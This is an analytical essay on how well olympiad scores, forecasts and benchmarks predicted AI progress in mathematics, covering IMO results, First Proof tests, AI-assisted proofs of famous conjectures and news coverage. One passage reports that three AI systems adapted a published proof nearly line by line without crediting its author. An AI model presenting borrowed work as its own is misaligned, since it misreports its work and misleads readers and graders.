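Other markets depended on outside bodies to confirm the result. Kalshi's real-money market, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, relied on the IMO Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets. Its "yes" shares cost about 30 cents around the spring of 2025, well below Manifold's price early that year. Polymarket, another real-money site, relied on the Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a separate prize for AI systems. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of Polymarket trades, shows the last "yes" shares selling for a tenth of a cent, even though two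 companies had announced gold-level scores.

The same thing happened the next year. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists "yes" shares at 82 cents before the contest. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* listed them at between 15 and 22 cents after two AI systems had officially scored 42 out of 42. Traders probably doubted that either named body would declare a winner. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so the exact price means little, but it was clearly not an estimate of whether AI could do olympiad mathematics.

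Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes similar disputes on other subjects, including a bet of more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. Kalshi has a staff member settle such disputes, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency. Rule writers can reduce ambiguity but can't foresee every case.

Metaculus, which collects forecasts without trading, kept the requirement that the AI be open-source, which Yudkowsky had rejected. Its question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), therefore stayed open after the 2025 results. In the November 2021 exchange, a participant had quoted the site's median date for the Grand Challenge as 2039. By about October 2024, the median for the open-source question was July 2026, and a later estimate was 15 August 2026. NVIDIA won an official gold in July 2026 with models that it also published,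 close to both 2026 estimates.

### Burnham's forecasts and the easy Problem 3

Greg Burnham published three main forecasts with Epoch AI just before the 2025 IMO, and none of them is easy to grade.

Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold if Google released its score. Google didn't announce a score, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong. But Burnham's reasoning held up. Almost all of the 70% came from a scenario in which the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem and a formal proof system solved the rest by long, uninspired calculation. The exam had one hard combinatorics problem, and Harmonic's formal system solved the other five problems, though it took days.

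The second forecast gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems "and thus either a bronze or silver medal". Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five. The forecast was right if "three" meant "at least three", but wrong if the medal was part of the prediction.

The third gave language models only a 5% chance of either producing a qualitatively creative solution or solving Problem 3 or 6. Both models solved Problem 3, so the forecast event happened. But Burnham had singled out those two problems because they are usually the hardest, and this Problem 3 was only of medium difficulty. Epoch AI quotes a mathematics YouTuber who found it "quite straightforward", and Burnham saw no new kind of creativity in the proofs.

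Burnham gave 5% to an event that happened as worded but not as intended. The log penalty is 4.3 bits under the wording and 0.07 bits under the intended meaning. The two scores differ because the wording used a problem's position as a substitute for its difficulty, then joined that condition with "or" to the event Burnham cared about.

A better question would have been whether a language model would solve a problem that Evan Chen rates at 35 or higher. The answer in 2025 was no, since Chen rated the hardest solved problem at 25. His ratings appear only after the exam and are one person's opinion, but forecasters could agree beforehand to accept them. They could also use the share of contestants who get full marks, which requires no judgement.

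Either measure would still describe how hard a problem is for people. Burnham noted that AlphaProof had solved a very hard algebra problem in 2024 by applying the given condition over and over. The organisers' grading guide had seven solutions, none of which resembled AlphaProof's. A forecast about creativity therefore also needs someone to read the proof, preferably a judge whom both sides chose in advance.

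Christiano's 2022 rule handled the 2025 exam better because it considered each problem's subject. But commenters on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* pointed out that the hardest slot might contain a three-variable inequality, which people find difficult but standard software can often solve. Christiano replied that over four contests there could easily be a 10% chance of such a problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That alone comes to 5%, more than the 4% Christiano had given the whole proposition. Christiano suggested instead asking someone who hadn't seen any AI results to pick the problem that looked hardest for a machine.

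### Forecasts for 2026

In about August 2025, traders in a small Manifold market, *How many points above the gold cutoff*, bet on how far the best AI would finish above the next year's gold cutoff. They gave it a 90% chance of at least reaching the cutoff and a 54% chance of beating it by 12 points or more. The best systems scored 42, which was 13 points above the cutoff of 29.

The second figure was probably too high, even though the event happened. An AI can finish 12 points above the boundary only if the boundary is 30 or lower, which was true in three of the seven years from 2020 to 2026. Even a forecaster who was certain of a perfect score should have hesitated to give a probability above 50%. The market had only seven traders, and its question depended on both the AI's performance and the human scores that determine the boundary.

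Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* asked only about a score of 42. Its price implied a 62% chance in about February 2026, and a commenter noted that it had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year. RedNote's perfect score, reported in July by Chen in the South China Morning Post, was therefore a mild surprise. For someone who agreed with the market's 62%, the result could raise the probability of any claim about AI by a factor of at most 1.6 (1/0.62). A superforecaster from 2022 who had not followed AI since then would have had to revise their views far more.

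*Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO, and listed this at the low end of what to expect that year. The perfect scores confirmed the prediction regardless of which problem counts as the hardest, because they required solving all of them.

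## Do larger tests and later events bear the contests out?

Like the 2025 olympiad, larger tests show that Google's gold-medal system was far ahead of public models, but they suggest that its olympiad score of 35 out of 42 was better than its usual standard. In October and November 2026, AI systems went well beyond anything a contest could measure when they helped to settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

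A contest's results can agree with those of other tests but fail to predict later performance, or the reverse. Exam researchers say a test has concurrent validity if its results match those of other tests taken at about the same time, and predictive validity if its results forecast later performance.

### Public models on MathArena

MathArena's tests on new competitions are the closest thing to a longer olympiad. Of its 162 problems from 2025, 130 came from four competitions that ask only for a final answer, and GPT-5 got 91.3% of those right. On the 2025 IMO, where human judges marked full proofs, it averaged 16 points out of 42, or 38%. That was the best score among six public models, but three points short of a bronze medal.

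Even these olympiad scores depended on picking the best of 32 drafts. Balunovic and colleagues report that one judge read some of the unselected drafts and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection.

GPT-5's final-answer score has a reported margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, calculated as if all 520 answers, four for each problem, were independent. If the four answers to a problem always agreed, the margin would be 4.9 points, so the right figure for new problems of the same kind lies between the two. Both margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in a six-problem score.

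Models that did well on one final-answer competition tended to do well on the others. Rank correlations between three of these competitions were above 0.8, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that a single competition is generally representative. That conclusion doesn't extend to proofs. Grok 4 was within a point of GPT-5 on final answers but scored 5 out of 42 on the IMO, partly because many of its first responses gave an answer with no explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12 points behind GPT-5 on final answers but came second on the IMO.

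### What IMO-Bench adds to 35 out of 42

Google DeepMind tested its gold-medal model on many more olympiad-style problems than the contest contained. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's IMO-Bench, which includes 400 short-answer problems (IMO-AnswerBench) and 60 proof problems (IMO-ProofBench). Experts reworded or altered the short-answer problems so that models could not rely on memory, which lowered every model's score.

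The harder half of the proof set has 30 problems, arranged as five olympiad papers. Olympiad medallists wrote three of the papers from scratch. The fourth is a reworded version of the 2024 IMO, and the fifth is the 2025 US national olympiad. Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7.

| Model | MathArena final answers | IMO 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
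| Gemini Deep Think (gold-medal version) | – | 83% | 80.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (public version) | – | – | 71.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 38% | 65.6% | 20.0% |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 12% | 73.1% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 32% | 68.2% | 17.6% |
| o3 | – | 17% | 61.1% | 20.5% |

The first IMO score is the official one, and MathArena measured the others. A score of 65.7% is 27.6 points per paper, below the gold cutoff in six of the seven years from 2020 to 2026. The average on the three new papers was 25.7 points.

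The two results are compatible. A system with a 65.7% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five out of six about a third of the time. The 2025 paper also suited a system of this level because it had only one hard problem. A system that solves everything except the hard problems would have scored 35 on that paper, but scores 28 on a normal one, close to the IMO-Bench average. "Strong silver" fits the larger sample better than "gold-medal level", which accurately described one result.

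Thirty problems still leave a lot of uncertainty. If each mark is treated as pass or fail, the Wilson interval for 65.7% runs from 48% to 80%, about half the width of the exact interval for five out of six. The gap between this score and those of the public models is too large to be due to chance.

IMO-Bench also tested the argument that existing models could have won gold with better software around them. On the three new papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.5% with the University of California scaffold that had reportedly matched the gold-medal systems in 2025, and 15.9% without it. The scaffold's success evidently did not carry over to new problems. Google's gold-medal model from July scored 61.1%. It was a real advance on what had been available, and the 18 new problems are much stronger evidence of this than the six contest problems.

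Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok that uses more computation, shows how misleading a score on one exam paper can be. It scored 76.2% on the US olympiad paper, ahead of the gold-medal model's 69.0%, but 11.1% on the three new papers. The US problems had been public for months by then, so Grok may have been trained on them, though the scores alone can't establish the cause.

Luong and colleagues write that IMO-Bench played a crucial part in developing Google's gold-medal model, so Google's developers had probably made choices that suited the test. This bias could have inflated the model's lead, but it also makes the below-gold average more convincing, because it should have raised that score.

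The one problem that the gold-medal systems missed was in combinatorics, and IMO-Bench, with 100 short-answer problems in each subject, can also help show whether models are weaker in that subject. Google's model scored 69% in combinatorics and 88% in geometry. Much of that gap is due to difficulty, since 46 of the combinatorics problems were in the hardest category, compared with 11 of the geometry problems. Number theory is a fairer comparison, with 47 problems in that category, and the model scored 78% in it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each scored about 25 points lower in combinatorics than in number theory. The weakness therefore seems to be common to many models, which one failure on a very hard problem could not have shown.

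### Newer scores and flawed questions

Open models soon passed the gold-medal model's short-answer score. LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max at 89.8% in June 2026, nearly 10 points higher. Google had published the problems by then, so some of the gain could come from training on them. Lean-IMO-Bench has 60 problems that require computer-checkable proofs. *Maestro* (2026) reports that its system proved 57 to 59 of them, depending on the model it used, while the best earlier system had proved 42.

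MathArena had 162 problems in the 2025 paper by Balunovic and colleagues, who predicted that models might solve nearly all the final-answer competitions as early as 2026. Stanford University's AIMS lab now lists 1,734 MathArena items. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists harder material added since the 2025 paper, including especially difficult competition problems and questions from recent research papers.

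A larger test has less sampling error, but it can also contain many faulty questions or wrong answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has 350 difficult problems with private answers. A review found errors in 42% of them, and Epoch AI revised 135 and removed 12, according to the references in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). An olympiad jury examines only six problems, and hundreds of contestants then work on them, so a serious mistake is unlikely to go unnoticed.

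### First Proof and research mathematics

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians began a project called First Proof because, according to *First Proof* (2026), it was "not yet clear" how well AI could solve research questions without expert help. They published ten problems that they had solved in their own work but never released. Anyone could try them, and nobody officially graded the attempts. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, and that its process was "not as clean" as a controlled evaluation.

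The second test, in June, removed most of these doubts. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers accepted only publicly available models and ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human help. Thirty specialists then met to grade the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each proof. The organisers published every result, including those of a Princeton system that had technical faults.

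The problems were deliberately close to the limit of what AI could do. Before the test, the contributors tried them on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten used. The test therefore avoided questions that AI could already answer easily, which were the main fault of the 2025 olympiad paper. Because of this selection, the scores do not estimate how often AI can solve an ordinary research problem.

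A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built the best system, ProofCouncil, which used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and consulted other companies' models when it was stuck. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives ProofCouncil's score as six out of ten. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it as six or seven, because some proofs were on the border between minor and major revisions. At this level, even careful human grading can leave a tenth of the total score in doubt.

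The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks for a problem about random differential equations, and one AI system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. A geometry problem had taken its contributor only about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof of a related result, in places line by line, and none properly credited the proof's author.

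The third test followed in October. The table shows how many problems each system solved, using First Proof's own counts and the correctness threshold in *From Solvers to Research* (2026).

| System | Main model in October | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | GPT-6 Astra | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 4 |
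| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | – | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that the top two systems improved and became cheaper. OpenAI's model cost $36 for all ten problems, down from $117, and ProofCouncil cost $1,888, down from about $3,200. The scores alone are weak evidence of improvement, because a rise from seven to nine out of ten would not be statistically significant (p = 0.58) even if the two sets had been equally hard. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Solutions to the October problems could run to 12 pages instead of eight, so those problems may have been harder.

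Comparisons between systems in October are more reliable because every system faced the same problems. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem the Kimi K3 system solved and seven more, a difference with p = 0.016 on the paired test.

That comparison also shows how little a high olympiad score could reveal by 2026. In the two unofficial runs on that year's IMO problems, Kimi K3 scored 42 and 35, both far above the gold boundary of 29, but it then solved none of the First Proof problems. Claude Opus 5 had a perfect olympiad score, and Anthropic's system based on Opus 5.5 solved three of the First Proof problems. That system left some unanswered, probably because wrong answers now carried a penalty. The runs used different software, so this isn't a clean experiment, but a contest on which nearly every leading model gets gold cannot predict which of them will be useful for research.

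### From a false start to the Riemann hypothesis

The first announcement after the 2025 golds that AI had solved open problems was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil said GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main database of Erdős problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

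Results on open problems came the next year. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In August, the company announced solutions to ten open problems, with computer-checked proofs. Bloom called the ten solutions "big news" and rated them above the May result.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372, from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI classed 63% of them as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. OpenAI had previously announced a rate of 45%. Success rates on open problems evidently depend heavily on which problems the developer chooses, but publishing the number attempted at least lets readers calculate a rate. Within days of the release, OpenAI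 had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

That day's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a computer-checkable version, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, whose exact answers take too long to compute. The proof means that, for many of these problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as finding the exact answer.

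The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

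This was a collaboration, unlike the olympiad runs. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is overwhelming evidence that a partnership like this can do mathematics of the highest importance. It doesn't show how often Claude would succeed alone, or how many other problems the two tried.

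### Programming from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI placed second in AtCoder's Heuristics division in 2025 and first in its Algorithm division in 2026. Because the divisions are different, the change in rank doesn't measure a year's improvement.

The problems in the 2026 contest provided better evidence of progress. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had usually solved earlier contests in under an hour. The Decoder reports that two of the 2026 problems were harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that the system had solved neither after two hours but later solved both. Minaiev said that the company's systems could not have solved most of the set six months earlier.

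The informatics olympiad is a more consistent series because its format stays the same. OpenAI's system scored at the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, and NVIDIA's unofficial run in 2026 beat the best human score. The entrants and their software changed, so the series tracks the best announced result in the field rather than one system's progress. Still, anyone who had extended the trend after 2025 would have correctly expected an AI to outscore every human contestant.

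### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

IBM's Watson is the best-known case of a contest win that carried over poorly to other tasks. In February 2011 it beat the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Over two games it won $77,147, while Jennings won $24,000 and Rutter $21,600.

There was enough data to leave little doubt that Watson was excellent at *Jeopardy!*. Two games contain more than a hundred clues, and Watson had also won 71% of 55 practice games against strong former champions. With three players in each game, an average contestant would win a third of the time. However, Watson's quick and precise buzzer presses accounted for part of its success.

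IBM then applied the Watson name and some of its methods to medicine. A University of Texas audit found in 2016 that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a Watson system for advising on cancer treatment and shelved it without using it in routine care. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022.

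Some studies of Watson for Oncology had looked encouraging. At a hospital in Bengaluru, its advice on breast cancer matched the doctors' in 93% of cases. But agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients would do better if their doctors used Watson.

Correctly answering even a thousand *Jeopardy!* clues could not show that Watson would cope with cancer cases. A clue has one short answer, usually stated somewhere in a reference work, and the host knows at once whether a contestant is right, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, several treatments may be reasonable, and the result may take years to appear.

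Olympiad and research mathematics have more in common, since both require proofs that experts or a computer can check. This made it more plausible that progress in one would lead to progress in the other, but that argument depends on the similarity between the tasks, not on the score of 35.

### Was the 2025 gold an early sign?

One reading of these events is that sceptics undervalued the 2025 golds. Within 16 months, AI had gone from school-level problems to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had credited its result to general methods, which people could reasonably expect to keep improving. IMO-Bench partly supports this reading, since it shows that Google's system was much further ahead of earlier models than critics could tell from the contest.

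The other reading is that the trend was already visible and the contest added little. In March 2025, Greg Burnham wrote that available models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for solving hard US olympiad problems. In Epoch AI's review of the contest, he later described Deep Think's olympiad results as "simply realizing this latent potential". MathArena's data support this reading. On one university-run tournament, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, and the best were near 90% a year later. That change was larger than anything the olympiad revealed, and it was measured on more problems and many more models.

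The second reading is stronger on the pace of progress. A single exam can show a level of ability, but measuring a rate of improvement requires at least two comparable results. Some well-informed people accepted the golds and still did not foresee what followed. In an interview with Epoch AI between the 2025 and 2026 olympiads, the mathematician Daniel Litt treated gold-medal performance as a good baseline for what AI could do. He judged the few open problems that AI had solved to be about as hard as an easy or middling IMO problem, and estimated that the tools raised mathematicians' productivity by no more than a percent or two. He also thought AI might settle mildly interesting conjectures within a year, a prediction that proved correct but far too modest.

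The medals were also a poor guide to which company would succeed, and the larger test was no better. OpenAI won gold in 2025 and later proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Anthropic announced no score at that olympiad. Luong and colleagues found that its public model Claude Opus 4 scored 2.9% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench in August 2025 and zero on the three new papers. Fifteen months later, a much newer Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

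### What would show that a contest was informative

A later success does not make an earlier contest informative, because the success might have been just as foreseeable without it. Suppose that in July 2025 a forecaster who knew only the benchmark results gave a 20% chance that AI would help prove a famous conjecture by the end of 2026, and thought an olympiad gold was 80% likely if such a proof was coming and 60% likely if not. The gold would then raise the forecast to 25%. If the proof arrived, both forecasts would probably have been too low, but the contest would still have added only five percentage points, reducing the log penalty from 2.32 bits to 2.

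So the right comparison is between forecasts made with and without the contest result. Exam researchers call the gain in accuracy from adding a test incremental validity. To measure it, they would record many AI systems' scores on the contest and on other tests, then wait for a later outcome such as a First Proof score. They would fit one forecast to the other tests alone and another to those tests plus the contest, and check which was more accurate on systems left out of the fitting. The sample would need to include systems that failed the contest or never announced a score, because nobody could tell from winners alone whether losing predicted anything.

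Dated forecasts offer an easier check. Researchers could find forecasting questions about research mathematics that were open in July 2025, measure how far the odds moved in the days after the gold-medal results, and score the odds from before and after against what happened. If the odds became more accurate, that would suggest forecasters learned something from the contest that they had not learned from benchmarks.

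Both methods would need several contests from different fields and periods. The systems of 2025 and 2026 benefited from many of the same advances, so their successes are closer to one independent case than to dozens, and Watson is a separate case with the opposite result.

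## How does news coverage make an uncertain result look decisive?

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. News outlets reported the result both as a gold medal for AI and as a win for human teenagers. Of the 630 students who competed, 26 scored higher than the systems, 46 scored the same and 558 scored lower. Both headlines were accurate, since reporters could compare the systems with either the medal boundary or the best students, but neither gave readers much idea of how good the systems were.

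### One score, opposite headlines

SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, led with the students' win. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* said the companies' most advanced systems "still can't beat an extremely smart teenager". But most IMO contestants fit that description, and the systems outscored 89% of contestants.

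Reuters led its story with two gold medals and "a breakthrough in math capabilities". Newspapers that ran the story wrote their own headlines and chose different verbs. Daily Sabah used "claim" in *Google, OpenAI's AI models claim gold at global math competition* (2025), the South China Morning Post used "win" in *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, and The Express Tribune used "earn". "Claim" was the safest verb because AI systems could not officially compete for medals.

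Scientific American published opposing verdicts on the results. *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with two OpenAI researchers, called them "a dramatic leap in performance", while the headline on Emily Riehl's opinion article said mathematicians weren't impressed. Riehl's text was less dismissive than its headline and acknowledged that the unreleased models had done far better than the public ones and that AI reasoning was improving dramatically.

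*Did Google DeepMind or OpenAI win gold* (Davies, 2025) presented the matter to Euronews readers as a question. The table lists what readers could learn from seven reports about the problems, the medal boundary and the conditions.

| Report | Difficulty | Medal boundary | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceDaily (AFP) | Not discussed | About 10% of students won gold | Computing power and human involvement unverified |
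| Popular Science | Hard even for mathematicians | About 10% won gold | Computing power and human involvement unverified |
| Daily Sabah (Reuters) | Not discussed | 67 students won gold | Google officially graded, OpenAI not entered |
| Davies | "Very hard" | About 10% won gold | Google's score confirmed, OpenAI's self-published |
| Axios | Not discussed | 67 students won gold | Only Google entered; no internet or tools |
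| Scientific American, interview | "Brutally tough" | 35 was the minimum for gold; 26 students scored higher | No internet or tools; three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs |
| Scientific American, opinion | Hard, but unlike research | Not given | Systems may pick the best of several attempts; methods unverified |

The share of students who won gold makes the medal sound exclusive, but it doesn't reveal that both systems had the lowest score that earned it. Only the interview included that fact. (The count of 67 was also too low, since the IMO's results list 72 golds.)

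None of the seven reports mentions that the exam had five problems of easy or medium difficulty and one that almost nobody could solve, which was the basis of Epoch AI's later criticism. Reporters could have noticed this from the students' results, without expert ratings. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, the IMO had released those results before Google's announcement, and only six students had full marks on Problem 6.

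Semafor's *Google, OpenAI models achieve unprecedented results at math competition* (2025) reported in its opening sentence that the models earned a gold-level score and that some of the students beat them. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the one-sided headlines.

### How a medal can make luck look like ability

The gold-medal cutoff reduces a score between 0 and 42 to gold or something less. If reporters cover gold medals but not near misses, the public hears mainly about systems that reached the cutoff. Some of those systems could reach it reliably, but others were lucky.

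Suppose two systems each have a 70% chance of solving any problem, and gold requires solving five out of six. If one solves five and the other solves four, reporters write about a gold medallist and may ignore the other system, although only chance separated them. With two such systems, one will win gold and the other will miss it 49% of the time.

If many such systems entered, 42% would win gold, and the winners would solve an average of 5.3 problems, or 88% of the paper. Readers who heard only about the winners would overestimate them, because the winners would average 70% on a new paper of the same difficulty. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger systems.

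| True chance of solving each problem | Chance of gold | Average score of those that win gold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 85% |
| 70% | 42% | 88% |
| 95% | 97% | 96% |

The winners' scores look similar even though the systems' abilities are very different. Covering only the winners makes the weakest system look 45 percentage points better than it is, and the strongest only one point better. Covering some near misses would reduce this distortion. If reporters wrote ten stories about each gold and two about each miss, the average score across stories about the 70% systems would be 81%.

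Google's gold-medal system did worse on the company's larger set of olympiad-style proofs than at the 2025 olympiad. Selection may be one reason, though a harder mix of problems could also explain the difference.

Reporting only the medal can reverse what a result suggests. Gold is 2.3 times as probable for the 95% system as for the 70% system. But a score of exactly five out of six is slightly more probable for the 70% system (30% against 23%), because the better system would usually have solved all six. A report of "gold" therefore favours the higher ability, even when the exact score was five out of six and slightly favours the lower one.

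The best measurements of how a threshold attracts coverage come from outside AI. Garz and Martin (2020), in *Media Influence on Vote Choices*, studied news about US unemployment. A change in the unemployment figure is no more important because it crosses a round number, but they found that crossing one caused a jump in coverage. These milestones also affected elections for state governor, and bad ones hurt incumbents about twice as much as good ones helped.

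The appendix to *Media Influence on Vote Choices* reports an average of 0.77 unemployment stories when the rate crossed no round-number milestone, 0.89 when it crossed a good one and 1.13 when it crossed a bad one. These raw averages probably overstate the effect of the round number, because bad milestones come when unemployment is rising, which is news in itself.

There are only scattered examples for AI contests. ByteDance's system solved four problems in 2025, a silver-level result, but of the seven reports in the table, only Riehl's article mentions it. The system also took days, which gave reporters another reason to leave it out. Several of the same reports mention Google's silver-level score from 2024, which was one point short of gold, so reporters don't ignore every near miss.

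### Who was first?

Companies can often claim to be first by choosing a suitable category. In 2025, OpenAI was the first to announce a gold-level score. Two days later, as Willison recorded, Google celebrated "the first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system".

The first perfect scores, in July 2026, were just as hard to rank. The South China Morning Post ran Chen's report under the headline "World's first AI model to earn perfect score at maths Olympiad". GMA News quotes RedNote's narrower claim that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the IMO's official judging. Huawei announced its perfect score on 22 July, the day Chen's report appeared. Both companies' systems had worked on the same six problems, so the order of the announcements doesn't show which was better.

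A system from the start-up Axiom Math also scored 42, in the unofficial tests by the investor Deedy Das. Axiom's software writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them. That check can be better evidence than an official mark that a proof is correct, but it isn't an official score. Axiom and RedNote could therefore each claim a different first.

A perfect score can also obscure the conditions under which it was achieved. Axiom (2026) reported 12 out of 12 on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, but its system solved only eight of the problems within the exam time. One proof took 518 minutes to generate, longer than the six-hour exam. Counting only the eight solved in time would reduce the exact lower confidence limit for its solve rate from 74% to 35%.

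Chen described RedNote's model as the lightest in its family, which made the perfect score sound more remarkable. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) later explained that the score came from a branch of the model running in a scaffold that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to check and improve them. By then, RedNote had released a different version without the scaffold, so people who download it can't assume it would repeat the result.

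### Claims that went beyond the contest

The boldest claim in the July 2025 coverage came from Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. Reuters quoted Jung as saying that solving hard problems in natural language "will enable the potential for collaboration between AI and mathematicians". Reuters went further in its paraphrase, reporting Jung as saying that, judging by the result, mathematicians would be solving open research problems with AI within a year.

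The South China Morning Post put a shortened version of the paraphrase in the line below its headline. This version left out the role of mathematicians and attributed the forecast to "one expert", so only people who read further learned that Jung worked with one of the two companies.

The forecast came true within ten months. In May 2026, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that five leading journals had accepted proofs from Axiom's system in articles written by people, which was close to the collaboration Jung had described. OpenAI's counterexample to an Erdős conjecture, announced the same month, makes it hard to object that AI had solved only minor problems.

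That doesn't mean the olympiad scores justified the forecast. Jung worked with Google's researchers and probably knew much more about their progress than the score showed. Jung's argument also relied on reasoning in natural language, whereas Axiom's system writes formal proofs. People who dismissed the forecast in 2025 because six exam problems couldn't support it were right about the weakness of that evidence, but they underestimated AI.

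Some claims rested on a single problem. OpenAI's model gave no answer to Problem 6, and the introduction to the Scientific American interview called this a major step towards solving AI's habit of making things up. Alexander Wei of OpenAI was more restrained, describing the model's awareness of what it didn't know as an early sign of progress. With only one such problem, the exact 95% confidence interval for how often the model declines to answer problems it can't solve extends down to 2.5%. A useful estimate would require testing the model on many problems it can't solve and counting how often it invents an answer.

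Reporters also understated what AI could do. Popular Science said that AI lacks the "logic" for complex mathematics and showed ChatGPT getting a multiplication wrong, even though the article was about two systems that had each just written five correct proofs.

The organisers of the June 2026 First Proof test had picked problems that people had solved and leading models had failed to solve, so the human "win" was a product of the test's design. Castelvecchi's report on the test nevertheless had a headline saying that humans had outperformed AI.

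### What studies of science news have found

The best evidence on how exaggeration gets into science news comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

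| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claims of cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or laboratory findings applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. That doesn't prove that better press releases would fix the news, because scientists who approve a bold press release may also make bold claims in interviews.

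The study didn't show that exaggerating helped universities get news coverage. In each of the three comparisons, exaggerated press releases got coverage about 7 percentage points more often than the others, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The confidence intervals include advantages of more than 20 points, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Adding caveats didn't seem to discourage journalists.

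In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier study, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They found that the share of press releases overstating a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after wide publicity for the first study. The link between overstatement in press releases and in news remained strong. The confidence intervals for the two percentages overlap, and the researchers warn that other factors could explain the fall.

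These studies used a published paper as the standard for judging exaggeration. An AI company may announce a contest score without publishing a paper, so researchers would have to compare the coverage with the official marks and the conditions of entry. Reporters seem to rely on announcements in a similar way. AFP and Popular Science both led with AI's defeat, but both also quoted the IMO president's praise for Google's "astonishing" solutions, which came from the company's announcement. Popular Science also took its warning about computing power from AFP, so outlets can pick up warnings from each other as well.

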